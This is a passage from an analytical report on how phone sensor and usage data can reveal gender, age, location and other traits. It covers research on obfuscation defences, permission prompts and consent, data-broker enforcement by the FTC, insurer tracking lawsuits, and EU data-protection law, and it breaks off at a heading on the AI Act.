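In 2018, Malekzadeh and colleagues also trained a new classifier on their protected data and found that it learned almost nothing about gender. Given the 93.7% result for a related autoencoder, one failed attack proves little, since another attacker may use a different network or train it better.

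Song and colleagues tested PATN against three types of classifier that were not used to train it, and it turned 29% to 37% of the classifiers' correct predictions into wrong ones. But they did not retrain an attacker on data protected by PATN. Training on altered examples is a standard way to make a classifier resist small changes, so PATN may soon become less effective against a company that knows about it. Gn and colleagues did not report retraining an attacker either. Khan and colleagues measured leakage again after suppression, apparently with newly trained classifiers, so their results are better evidence of how well protection holds up against retraining.

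**Combining windows** is another option for an attacker. If the errors of the attacker who faces the coin toss were independent from one window to the next, a majority vote over five windows would raise accuracy from 77.2% to about 92%. The gain would be smaller if the attacker consistently misclassified certain people, but each new coin toss gives the attacker another chance. Hajihassani and colleagues do not report such a test. Malekzadeh and colleagues compared entire recordings and found that gender predictions were close to random guessing. PATN held up reasonably well when Song and colleagues shifted the attacker's window by a second or made it up to five times as long, but they had not trained these attackers on protected data.

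An attacker may also go after an attribute nobody protected. When Yang and Ardakanian hid gender in MobiAct, they checked whether a classifier could still sort people into three weight classes. The table shows how many percentage points each accuracy was from random guessing:

| Protection for gender | Gender | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| ObscureNet, an earlier system trained against an adversary | 2.2 | 39.1 |
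| PrivDiffuser | 1.4 | 16.1 |
| CLOAK | 0.1 | 8.6 |

ObscureNet hid gender well but left weight easy to infer. CLOAK's approach of keeping only the information needed for activity recognition was more effective, though some information about weight remained. This approach works less well when an app needs more information. When CLOAK had to preserve both activity and weight, the accuracy of inferring gender was 8.8 percentage points from that of guessing, and accuracy for weight fell from 91.7% to 80.2%.

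Step counts alone can reveal personal attributes, since Surma and colleagues used them to predict gender and age group. PATN leaves step counts almost unchanged, so an attacker could ignore the details it alters, count the steps and use a similar model. Less detailed counts might not prevent this, because Surma and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted age and gender from daily totals, although it needed 259 days of them.

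### Slower readings, local processing and withholding the sensor

Operating systems could give apps fewer sensor readings per second. But A-GE, the age check based on how someone holds a phone, lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when Gharib and colleagues reduced the rate from 500 readings a second to 60.

A sensor can capture oscillations of up to half its reading rate. At 60 readings a second, that is 30 hertz, well above the 9 to 12 hertz range where Ruhan and colleagues found differences between how men and women walk. A limit of 18 readings a second would remove that range but keep the rhythm of steps, which also differs by gender. A limit low enough to hide the rhythm would stop the step counter from working.

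Gender was harder to predict for new people in MobiAct, where sensors took 20 readings a second, than in MotionSense, where they took 50. But the phones in MobiAct also faced different ways, so the lower rate may not be the reason.

A-GE's accuracy depended more on the length of the recording than on the sampling rate, and it improved substantially as the window grew from one second to about five. Limiting how long an app can read the sensors might therefore help more than limiting the rate, but a step counter or a game needs to read them for much longer than five seconds.

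**Processing on the device** keeps the sensor readings on the phone. A-GE sends only a yes or no answer, and a fitness app could likewise upload only a step count. This protects users better than altering the data, because the company receives only the result and has no other data from which to infer gender. However, a service could still combine repeated answers to learn more. If it asked about every minimum age from 14 to 21, it could work out the exact age of a user in that range, provided the answers were correct.

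Local processing also requires trust in the software that does it. An app can promise to upload only step counts and still read the raw sensors without asking the user for permission. The transformations have a similar weakness, because Hajihassani and colleagues assume that all readings pass through their system before any app sees them, which they note may require operating system support. Speed is less of an obstacle. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, the main steps took under six milliseconds per MotionSense window, and a new window was due every 200 milliseconds.

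The surest way to block an inference from motion is to withhold the motion sensors from the app, because an attacker can't retrain a model on readings the app never receives. But step counting, activity recognition and tilt controls then stop working in that app. Malekzadeh and colleagues wanted to replace this all-or-nothing choice. Withholding the sensors also doesn't block inferences from other records, such as keystrokes and swipes on the app's own screen.

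## What permission prompts cover and what people understand

When Hazan and Shabtai predicted gender from phone data in 2015, they chose types of data "assumed to inflict minimal risk". The Jerusalem Post went further, reporting that any app in Google's store could use the method on its users "without invading their privacy".

The phrase "minimal risk" seems to come from Google's Android documentation, which uses almost the same words to define a "normal" permission, one that needs no prompt. Hazan and Shabtai were probably relying on this classification, which is not based on what a model can infer from the data. Their inputs included the list of installed apps, most of which Google has since decided to hide.

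The newspaper's claim has some merit. It compared the method with earlier software that analysed what people wrote, and counting apps and measuring motion are less intrusive than reading messages. The method also doesn't need the user's name. Most people already reveal their gender to strangers in public. The proposed use was advertising, where a wrong guess usually does the user little harm.

People who know that strangers can see them may still not know that a game is guessing their gender from the way the phone moves, so they can't refuse or correct the guess. According to the newspaper, the prediction was available as soon as installation finished, before the user had entered anything. Leaving out the user's name doesn't help much, since a company can choose an advertisement or a price for someone it can't name. Users didn't necessarily agree to the method, though it may well have been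 less invasive than the alternative.

### Four conditions for valid consent

In medicine and research, consent usually counts as valid only if people know what they are agreeing to, understand it, and can freely refuse or later withdraw. European data-protection law has similar conditions. Permission prompts only partly meet these conditions, because they cover access to a type of data but not what a company may infer from it.

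Permission prompts give users little information. Android's prompt shows no reason for the request. Apple's does, but Radway and colleagues note that Apple sets few requirements for what the reason must say, so developers mostly describe the benefits of sharing. Apple's and Google's app stores also publish developers' descriptions of how they handle data, but neither company can check what happens on a developer's servers, where the models that infer personal attributes would usually run.

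How well people understand what they are sharing depends on the type of data. Someone who shares a calendar full of therapy appointments could work out what it reveals, but would need to know that men and women differ in the timing of their steps to realize that accelerometer data reveals gender.

The choice is also only partly free, because one answer covers every use of the data. A person who wants directions has to share her location, and that lets the company guess her income from her neighbourhood. She can avoid the guess only by giving up the directions.

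Withdrawing consent by turning a permission off stops the app from collecting more data, but it doesn't delete the data the company already has or the predictions it has made. It also doesn't remove the person's influence on a model the company has already trained.

Better consent is possible, at least in a study. Radway and colleagues told participants in advance that their app, Priva-See, might draw sensitive and inaccurate inferences, showed them the results, and then deleted the raw data and the inferences. An advertising company would have little reason to do any of this voluntarily.

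### Sensors that apps can read without asking

No one asks the user about live motion readings, so none of the four conditions is met. Apple's developer guide *Device sensors* lists the sensors for which an app must explain to the user how it uses the data. The list includes the camera, microphone, location and step counter, but not the accelerometer or gyroscope.

Apple says an app needs permission to have iOS record accelerometer readings for it over a set period, such as 20 minutes. But the app can build a similar record by saving live readings while it is open. Apple leaves developers to deal with this risk. It warns them in its guide that a large set of samples may be sensitive even if single samples are not, and tells them to protect any personal information they derive from sensors.

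Czybik, Hanfeld and Rieck (2026), in *On the Same Track*, tested what an app could learn about train journeys from the magnetometer, which also needs no prompt. Most railways in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Sweden use a current that alternates 16.7 times a second. The current in the overhead line creates a magnetic field that phones in the carriages can measure.

The researchers detected train rides by checking whether the signal at 16.7 hertz stood out from neighbouring frequencies. They tested this on 217 journeys during which volunteers used their phones as usual, and on recordings of other activities. With two minutes of readings from the first five minutes of a ride, the detector reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.93, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

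They also tested whether an app's owner could tell that two people were on the same train. The current rises and falls as the trains on a section of line accelerate and brake, so phones on the same train record the same pattern. A neural network that compared 15 minutes of readings from two phones reached a coefficient of 0.79. The pattern doesn't show where the train is, but if one passenger has shared her location, a match reveals the other's too.

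The scores for this second test correspond to about 90% accuracy when half of the pairs are on the same train. Searching among many phones would be harder. Suppose 10,000 train passengers have the app, 300 of them are on the same train as a particular person, and the network is wrong 10% of the time, both for people on that train and for people on other trains. It would correctly match 270 of the 300 but also wrongly match 970 people on other trains, so only about 22% of its matches would be correct. The researchers also assume that the app can record in the background, which Android now restricts.

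In the earlier magnetometer study by Perez and colleagues, the model recognised types of places about as accurately on phones missing from the training data (39.5%) as in new places (40.5%). The paper's summary describes six types of places, but its main text describes ten, for which guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was 100% when the training data included the same phone in the same place, but in that test the training and test data were different minutes of the same ten-minute recordings.

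Neither study predicted age or gender, but they show that apps can get around the location prompt to some extent, even though phone makers consider location sensitive enough to protect.

### What people learn from Google's store

People can also read about an app before they install it. Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, tested how much this helps. In 2024 they showed 190 Android users in the United States a copy of the store page for a dating or news app. Each participant read the app's description, then three sources of privacy information:

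- the "data safety" section, a short summary written by the developer
- the privacy policy, which the researchers had shortened
- the list of permissions

After reading only the description, 51.6% of participants agreed that the app could collect, use and perhaps share sensitive information about them, and 37.4% were concerned about its overall privacy risks. Agreement rose to 78.9% after the data safety section, 70.0% after the permission list and 84.7% after the privacy policy. Concern rose to 49.5% after the data safety section, 63.2% after the permission list and 46.8% after the privacy policy, though the last increase was not statistically significant.

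Participants understood the details less well. Xiang and colleagues gave them lists of possible practices and asked them to select the ones that applied. The table shows how many participants judged at least 80% of the items correctly:

| Subject | Data safety section | Privacy policy | Permission list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 75.8% | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| Data shared with others | 55.4% | 13.6% | – |
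| Users' rights over their data | 76.6% | 7.9% | – |
| Storage of data | – | 15.7% | – |

The scores are not fully comparable, because the privacy policies contained more to remember. The data safety sections, for instance, mentioned at most one user right. Participants most often ranked the privacy policy as the most effective of the three, although few could identify what it said about sharing, rights or storage. This suggests that people can feel well informed without knowing much about what they would be agreeing to.

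Of the 53 participants who weren't worried after reading the permission list, seven said this was because they could manage the permissions themselves. Managing permissions lets them control future access but doesn't undo an inference the company has already made.

These results are probably close to the best that can be expected, because participants spent an average of 9 to 12.5 minutes on each source and nearly all used a computer instead of a phone. Only 43.7% said that they often checked privacy policies before installing an app. The study covered types of data and their purposes but not inferences, which are presumably harder to understand.

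Describing the sensors in more detail may not help much. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (2016), a pilot study of how people judge the risks of phone sensors, suggests that some descriptions are too technical for users. An accurate definition of a gyroscope also doesn't explain what a company can learn from its readings.

### How seeing inferences changed willingness to share

Radway and colleagues asked 465 participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Participants answered before using Priva-See and again after seeing five inferences about themselves and the model's reasons for each.

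The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings for each type of data. It works much like the logistic regression in Marta's example, but with several cut-offs, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. For photos, the cut-off for being at least somewhat comfortable was −0.061, and seeing the inferences lowered a participant's score by 1.132. For a typical participant, the probability of being comfortable was therefore

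before: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.061)) ≈ 52%

after: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.061 + 1.132)) ≈ 26%

The same calculation for all four types of data gives:

| Data | Comfortable before | Comfortable after |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

Contacts changed least, but few people were comfortable sharing them to begin with.

Comfort fell most among participants who disliked the inferences they saw. For photos, the odds of a higher rating fell by about 83% among people whose comfort with the inferences was one standard deviation below average, and by about 39% among those one standard deviation above. The figures don't clearly support Radway and colleagues' conclusion that accurate inferences had a larger effect than inaccurate ones. For photos, calendar and location, the estimated effect of accuracy could easily be zero. Only the result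 for contacts appears certain, but its standard errors are about 50 times smaller than those for the other three. Because the same people answered all the questions, the software probably failed to estimate these errors properly.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person whose income Priva-See had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might make the same mistake. When people disliked an accurate inference, they usually said that the information was sensitive or private. A warning that mentions only how much an app can correctly infer would therefore leave out many people's objection to being wrongly described.

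In response to an optional question at the end, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before.

It is hard to tell how much of this change would last. The researchers measured what people said immediately afterwards, not which permissions they later granted. Participants could easily guess that the study was about privacy, and may have exaggerated their concern. No comparison group used a similar app without seeing inferences. Between the two sets of ratings, participants also watched a video warning about sensitive inferences, which may have had some effect by itself. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, and those who agreed were willing to let researchers analyse their photos, so more cautious people might have reacted differently.

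The study also provides little information about motion sensors. People can fairly easily see how a model inferred an illness from a calendar entry. They might be more surprised, or less bothered, if a model correctly guessed their gender from the way they walk, but nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

### Why better-informed consent may not be enough

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people couldn't protect themselves by making one decision at a time, even if every prompt were clear and everyone understood it. There are too many companies to deal with, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when shared.

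Participants in the Google Play study spent about 33 minutes on the three sources of information for one app. Malmi and Weber's American users had about 83 apps each, so reading about all of them at that pace would take about 46 hours, even with shortened privacy policies. The reader would still have to guess what a data broker might learn by combining calendar data from one app with location data from another.

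Many people want to share data in return for a service, and forbidding it would also take away a choice. Solove called this a dilemma in his title, and he did not conclude that someone else should simply decide for people.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that when a few people disclose something about themselves, a company can infer the same thing about others who resemble them. Refusing to disclose may then protect a person very little.

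A company could pay 2,000 volunteers to state their age and share their motion data, train a model on that data, and apply the model to ten million other users, whose phones already send the company the same kind of readings. A user who has always left the age field empty would then have a predicted age. She didn't consent to this, and the volunteers could consent only for themselves. No single volunteer could have prevented it by refusing, because a model trained on the other 1,999 would be almost identical.

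The numbers in this example are not far-fetched. In the Alipay study, the researchers needed labels from only 400 people to build a model that they applied to more than 219,000 others. (All of them had agreed to take part, but the method would work in the same way on people who hadn't.)

The train study shows how the same problem can arise without any demographic model. If 300 passengers have an app that reads the magnetometer and each has a 1% chance of having shared their location with it, the chance that at least one of them has done so is

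1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The app's owner could then estimate where the others are, subject to the false matches described above.

This argument applies only if the company has some data about the person who refuses. If she shares neither her age nor her motion data, a model trained on volunteers' data has no input. Refusal therefore still has some value for photos and calendars, which require a permission prompt, but it has the least value for motion sensors, where she has no prompt to refuse. The model may also work poorly on people who differ from the volunteers, but this hardly protects them, since the company may act on its wrong guesses too.

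### Warnings, repeated consent, defaults and limits

The simplest fix is to warn people about what apps can infer. In the Google Play study, 73.2% of participants wanted the store to highlight privacy risks, more than chose any other improvement. Radway and colleagues suggest that a location prompt should explain that an app can probably work out where the user lives and works. They also propose showing people a preview of possible inferences before they share data, ideally computed on the phone.

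A warning can cover only the inferences its writer knows about. One written for the magnetometer a few years ago would probably not have mentioned shared train journeys. A warning that listed everything a sensor could conceivably reveal would look much the same on every game and fitness app, and people would soon stop reading it. A preview would be more informative, but it would show only what the phone's own model could infer, and a company might have a better model.

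Radway and colleagues also want separate consent for accessing data and for inferring sensitive attributes from it. A person who wants directions could then share her location without agreeing to have her income guessed. But the phone can enforce only her choice about access. Once her location reaches a company's server, she has to rely on the company to keep its promise not to infer her income.

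Asking again later would help with data that didn't exist when the user first agreed. Someone may give an app access to her photos years before she photographs a medical bill. Radway and colleagues propose that a model on the phone look for such items and suggest protecting them. They also propose that the phone keep a log of which photos an app has opened. Apple's current log shows only that an app used the photo library. These measures would make people better informed, but they would also give people more decisions to make, and Solove already considered the number unmanageable. Only 36.8% of participants in the Google Play study wanted the store to make them read privacy information before installing an app.

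Better defaults would avoid this, because they protect people who do nothing. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring permission to use the magnetometer, limiting its reading rate, or combining the two so that apps need permission only for fast readings. A limit below 35 readings a second would block both of their inferences, although it might also interfere with step counting or gesture detection. I expect the combination would produce far fewer prompts than requiring permission for every use. However, the limit would not stop anyone from guessing the type of place, because Perez and colleagues did that with only one reading a second.

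The remaining option is to prohibit some inferences even if the user has agreed to them. This is the most direct answer to Barocas and Nissenbaum, because it would protect people regardless of what others disclose. Radway and colleagues want the companies that supply language models to ban their use for privacy-invasive inferences. They point out that Google's rules for its models forbid handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app like Priva-See has consent for the raw data. They found no Google rule that specifically covers what the app then infers.

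Such a ban would need exceptions for assistants that people have asked to learn their habits, and for age checks that people prefer to showing an identity document. It would also be difficult to enforce. Priva-See ran openly available models on a university's own computers, where the models' developers could not see what the researchers used them to infer.

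## Secondary use of phone data and the rules on it

Someone who wants to predict gender from phone data rarely has to collect new data. A fitness company already has motion readings, a telephone operator has call records, and an advertising exchange has the names of the apps people open. Using such data to infer gender is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. By then the phone's owner has already answered any permission prompt, so how the data are used depends on the law and on whoever holds them.

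### A model from 29 people and a public dataset

For *Information We Can Extract About a User* (2022), Ali had 29 people use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Twitter for 60 seconds at a time while an Android app recorded the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer. Models trained on the 112 recordings predicted gender with 98.2% accuracy and age bracket with 92.5%. Each person supplied about four recordings, and Ali does not mention keeping them together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the models may have recognised individuals rather than general signs of gender or age.

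Ali then applied the models to 2,947 entries from a public dataset at the University of California, Irvine. Other researchers had recorded the data to study activity recognition, while volunteers walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The dataset does not include the volunteers' gender, age or handedness.

The gender model labelled all 2,947 entries "male". The entries have no true gender labels, so nobody can calculate the model's accuracy, but the other two models' results give good reason to doubt it. The age model put 41% of the sitting entries but only 6% of the walking entries in the 30–35 bracket, even though the same volunteers performed all the activities. The volunteers wore the phone at the waist rather than holding it, yet the handedness model labelled every sitting, standing and walking entry "left hand", and Ali concluded that most of them were left-handed. This model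 was right only 43.4% of the time on Ali's own participants.

Ali presents the experiment as evidence of a privacy risk. The experiment is poor evidence that the attributes can be extracted, but it shows that little prevents people from trying. Anyone can download the dataset, and the volunteers had no say in this use of it. If someone republished the dataset with these predictions in a "gender" column, later researchers might also mistake wrong guesses for facts.

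### From an advertising auction to a predicted gender

The data broker Mobilewalla offers predictions of this kind commercially. Mobilewalla's *Feature Mart Data Dictionary*, which is undated, lists the following among the fields available for a phone:

| Field | Values | Confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female | Self-declared, high, medium, low |
| Age | 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55 and over | Self-declared, high, medium, low |
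| Income | High, average, low | None listed |

A buyer who ignores the confidence level can't tell whether someone typed an age into a form or a model guessed it. Mobilewalla doesn't state how often its "high" confidence predictions are right. In its example for an Android phone, ages 18–24 score 0.385 and ages 25–34 score 0.143, but the predicted bracket is 25–34, with high confidence. The example may be invented, or the prediction may use other data.

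The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, investigated where Mobilewalla got its data. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, much of it came from the auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees:

1. Someone opens an app that shows advertisements. Code in the app sends an exchange the phone's advertising identifier, the name of the app and, if location sharing is on, the phone's precise location.
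2. The exchange passes these details to advertisers, who bid within a fraction of a second.
3. The winner shows its advertisement, but the losers have seen the same details.

The FTC alleges that Mobilewalla kept the details even when it lost an auction, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. By the company's estimate, the auctions supplied about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020. It collected more than two billion identifiers in that period, many without a location but with other data such as the app's name. Enough app names for one identifier form a partial list of that person's apps, and Malmi and Weber predicted gender from this kind of data. The FTC doesn't state in its complaint which data Mobilewalla used for its gender field.

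Mobilewalla also sorted people into groups for advertisers by drawing virtual boundaries, called geofences, around places and finding the phones that had been inside. Its groups included pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers and, according to a statement by commissioners Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter, workers involved in union organising. In June 2020 it published a report on the race and gender of people protesting over the death of George Floyd. It estimated race from the places of worship the protesters' phones had visited earlier. An employee explained in an email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". Mobilewalla had to guess the race of individuals to produce the totals it published.

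Other uses were unrelated to advertising. One client wanted to recruit a competitor's nurses, so Mobilewalla drew geofences around the nurses' homes and workplaces. The company also passed location histories to clients for government purposes.

Mobilewalla relied on its suppliers to obtain consent and did little to check that they had. Some suppliers gathered data from thousands of apps, but the FTC alleges that Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy notices of only three to five apps, and only once. If 20% of a supplier's apps had inadequate notices, a check of five apps would miss all of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). When a prospective client asked for specific consent from American consumers, an employee wrote that the deal was dead.

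### The FTC's orders

US federal law has no general rule against secondary use. The FTC relies instead on its power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Injury is hard to avoid when it comes from a company people have never heard of.

Mobilewalla settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 13 January 2025 binds the company for 20 years and bars it from keeping personal data from advertising auctions for any purpose except bidding. The FTC said it had never before alleged that this practice was unfair. The order also bars Mobilewalla from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics, churches and union offices, and from selling data that could reveal where someone lives.

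The order also covers inferences. Mobilewalla had 90 days to delete location data for which it couldn't show consent, and 120 days to delete any "data product" built from that data, including models, predictions and groupings of people. It could keep these if it obtained proof of consent or made the location data anonymous or non-sensitive in time. This goes further than switching off a phone permission, which leaves earlier predictions in place.

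The FTC finalised a similar order in the same month against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which, according to the FTC (2025), had sold lists of people who visited healthcare facilities and places of worship. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* reports that the FTC also alleged that creating and selling inferences about people's medical conditions, politics and religion was unlawful in itself, apart from the sale of the underlying location data.

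The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Gravy also requires the company's contracts to forbid customers from using the data to find people's homes or to link individuals with protests or LGBTQ+ venues. Gravy must plant marked records in the data so that it can detect resale. But deletion came too late for many people. Radway and colleagues report that in 2025 hackers stole terabytes of Gravy's location data, which had been gathered from thousands of apps, including pregnancy trackers.

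Both deletion rules depend on location data. A gender prediction that Mobilewalla made from app names bought from another broker would not be a "data product" under its order, because no location data went into it. Mobilewalla would have to publish a schedule for deleting the prediction, but could still sell it.

In a statement that the FTC published with the Mobilewalla case, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued that any list of sensitive characteristics would be arbitrary or political, and pointed out that this one included political protests but not gun ownership. He has a point about the choice of items, but a company can check a list of places against a map. Under a general ban on sensitive inferences, it would have to guess what a court might consider sensitive.

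### Driving data from phone apps

On 13 January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and companies in its Arity data business over software they had supplied to makers of other apps. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), people who downloaded one of those apps unknowingly downloaded Allstate's software too. Texas alleges that the software recorded location and used motion sensors to record movement, and that Allstate collected data on over 45 million people. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), Texas also alleges that insurers used the data to raise premiums or refuse cover.

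The Texas case has so far mainly been about whether the state can sue there. A judge dismissed the claims against Allstate Corporation and Arity 875 in April 2025 because neither company had enough presence in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reported that the appeal judges seemed split at a hearing on 21 May 2026. The state's *Motion for Substitution of Lead Counsel* (2025), filed in December, lists five other Allstate and Arity companies as defendants.

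A federal case about the same tracking has progressed further. Stempel (2026), in *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*, reports that a judge in Chicago let drivers pursue 35 of their 38 claims in March. The apps involved include GasBuddy, which helps users find cheap petrol, and Life360, which shows families where their members are. Allstate argues that its privacy policies disclosed that data might be collected, and says users choose to share driving data after a clear notice.

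One claim is that Arity reported people's driving inaccurately, including on trips when they were passengers. A phone records a car's braking whether its owner is driving or riding as a passenger. If cars carried 1.5 people on average and everyone's phone ran the software, a third of the recorded trips would be passengers' trips. A driver who brakes hard could raise a passenger's insurance premium unless the software can tell drivers from passengers.

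These cases have not yet established whether the collection was lawful. In a similar dispute about data from cars, General Motors agreed to pay $220 million, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Settlement with GM, Company to Pay $220 Million*).

### Population statistics

Some secondary use is meant to help the public. Felbo and colleagues had disaster relief in mind. They also mention that phone records have informed public health policy and that an expert group advising the United Nations recommended using phone data to measure progress on development goals.

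Statistics can tolerate much less accurate predictions than decisions about individuals. Suppose a model recognises a share s of women and wrongly labels a share f of men as women. If the true share of women is p, the model will report

q = sp + f(1 − p)

so a statistician who knows s and f can recover the true share:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With s = 80% and f = 20%, a region where 30% of phone users are women would appear to have 38% women, and the formula corrects this to (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 30%. But the correction is only reliable if s and f are accurate for that region. If the model recognised only 70% of the women there, the uncorrected figure would be 35%, and the same formula would give 25%. People without phones would still be missing from the figures.

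In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On surveyed 856 phone users in Rwanda, trained a model on their answers and call records, and used it to estimate the wealth of 1.5 million others. They averaged those estimates by district to map wealth.

Togo later used similar predictions to choose who received emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than choosing recipients by area. Choosing from a full register of households would have done better, but Togo had none. When a wrong prediction excluded a family, that family did not get the money, and correcting the average would not change that.

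### Age inference by online services

Online services have begun to use records of behaviour to infer age. YouTube, OpenAI and Meta have each described the signals they use and what users can do about mistakes:

| Service | Signals | If it wrongly treats an adult as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (United States, from August 2025) | Types of videos searched for and watched, age of the account | Show an identity document, a credit card or a selfie |
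| ChatGPT (from January 2026) | Stated age, age of the account, times of day active, patterns of use | Verify age with a selfie or identity document through an outside company, Persona |
| Instagram (US test from April 2025) | Signals such as birthday messages that mention an age | Change the account's settings back |

None of these companies lists motion sensors among its signals. They use records they already kept to run the service, so this is also secondary use, although many users would accept the purpose of protecting children.

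Complaints correct errors in only one direction, because an adult who loses access to something has a reason to complain and a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult does not. Adults who complain to YouTube or OpenAI must usually provide a photo or document, which inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some lawmakers would rather have people state their age once. *Your phone or computer may soon ask how old you are* (Bradbury, 2026) describes California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from January 2027. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android will have to ask for the user's age during setup, and devices already in use must follow by July of that year. Apps will receive only the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Colorado has passed a similar requirement. In late August 2026, California's legislature voted to exempt certain open-source systems, and in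 early September that bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

An app that receives a user's age bracket has less reason to analyse their behaviour, but children or parents can give a false age. California's law requires developers to rely on their own information if it is "clear and convincing" and contradicts the bracket. It is unclear whether a model's prediction could meet that standard. If it could, the law might encourage developers to infer age from behaviour, the practice it seems to replace.

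### A step counter under EU law

A German company might offer a free step-counting app that uploads motion readings with an account number. A year later, the company might want to use the readings to predict each user's gender and sell the predictions to advertisers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the readings because the account number links them to a person. It almost certainly applies to the predictions too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, so the term covers assessments of a person as well as facts. A user can therefore ask for a copy of her predicted gender and have it corrected.

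Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process the data in ways incompatible with them. The Article 29 Working Party advised in 2013 that phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "future research" are usually too general to count as specified purposes without more detail.

If the user hasn't consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether it is compatible:

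| Factor | The step counter |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since nobody needs a user's gender to count steps |
| Context and relationship with the user | Users expect a step count and perhaps some advertising |
| Nature of the data | Gender has no special protection, but motion can hint at illness |
| Consequences for the user | Usually small for an advertisement, larger if an insurer buys the prediction |
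| Safeguards | Replacing the account number with a code helps little if advertisers must still reach the person |

The GDPR does not set weights for these factors. Under them, the company could probably use the readings to make the step counter more accurate, but it would probably need new consent to sell gender predictions. Even if it could rely on a legal ground other than consent, a user would have an absolute right under Article 21 to stop the company from profiling them for direct marketing.

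The EU's ePrivacy Directive may apply as soon as an app reads information from a phone. It requires consent unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Reading the accelerometer is necessary for counting steps but not for predicting gender. It is less clear how the rule applies if a company collected accelerometer data to count steps and later decided to use it to predict gender.

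The GDPR allows more reuse of data for **scientific research and statistics**. Article 5 treats this reuse as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. These include using no more data than necessary and removing identities where the research allows it. The company could therefore share coded readings with a university that studies how walking differs between men and women, subject to the GDPR's other rules.

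The exception for statistics covers totals. According to recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, nobody may use the results or the personal data to support a decision about a particular person. The exception would cover an estimate of how many women live in a district, but not a system like Togo's, which chose individual recipients. Commercial research is harder to classify. Recital 159 includes privately funded work in scientific research, but a company testing whether predicting customers' gender increases shoe sales may find it difficult to show that its work qualifies.

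### Data that reveal sensitive traits indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to certain data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use such data. Article 9 does not list gender, age or income.

The Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly in three cases. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though no declaration stated it. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that a record of visits to certain apps and websites could also reveal traits protected by Article 9. The protection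 applied whether or not the information was correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even if it was only likely that the medicine was for the customer.

Under the second ruling, a list of apps that includes a gay dating app would probably fall under Article 9 even if its holder only wanted to predict gender, and a false inference about someone's religion would be treated as strictly as a true one.

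Whether step-counter readings count as health data depends largely on how likely or practical a health inference has to be, which remains unsettled. A specialist might detect a tremor or a limp in the readings. If that possibility were enough, almost every motion record would be health data, and a fitness app would need explicit consent to count steps. The Court has not ruled that it is enough, and a medicine order points to an illness much more directly than a step count does.

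In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Further processing for research would count as compatible with the original purpose without the test in Article 6(4), and a new definition of scientific research would include research that also serves a commercial interest. The German company would have a better argument for its gender study, though still not for selling predictions about individual users. A leaked draft would also have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal sensitive traits, which would have undone much of the three rulings, but the Commission left this out of the published proposal. The proposal is not binding unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

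### Biometric categorisation under the AI Act

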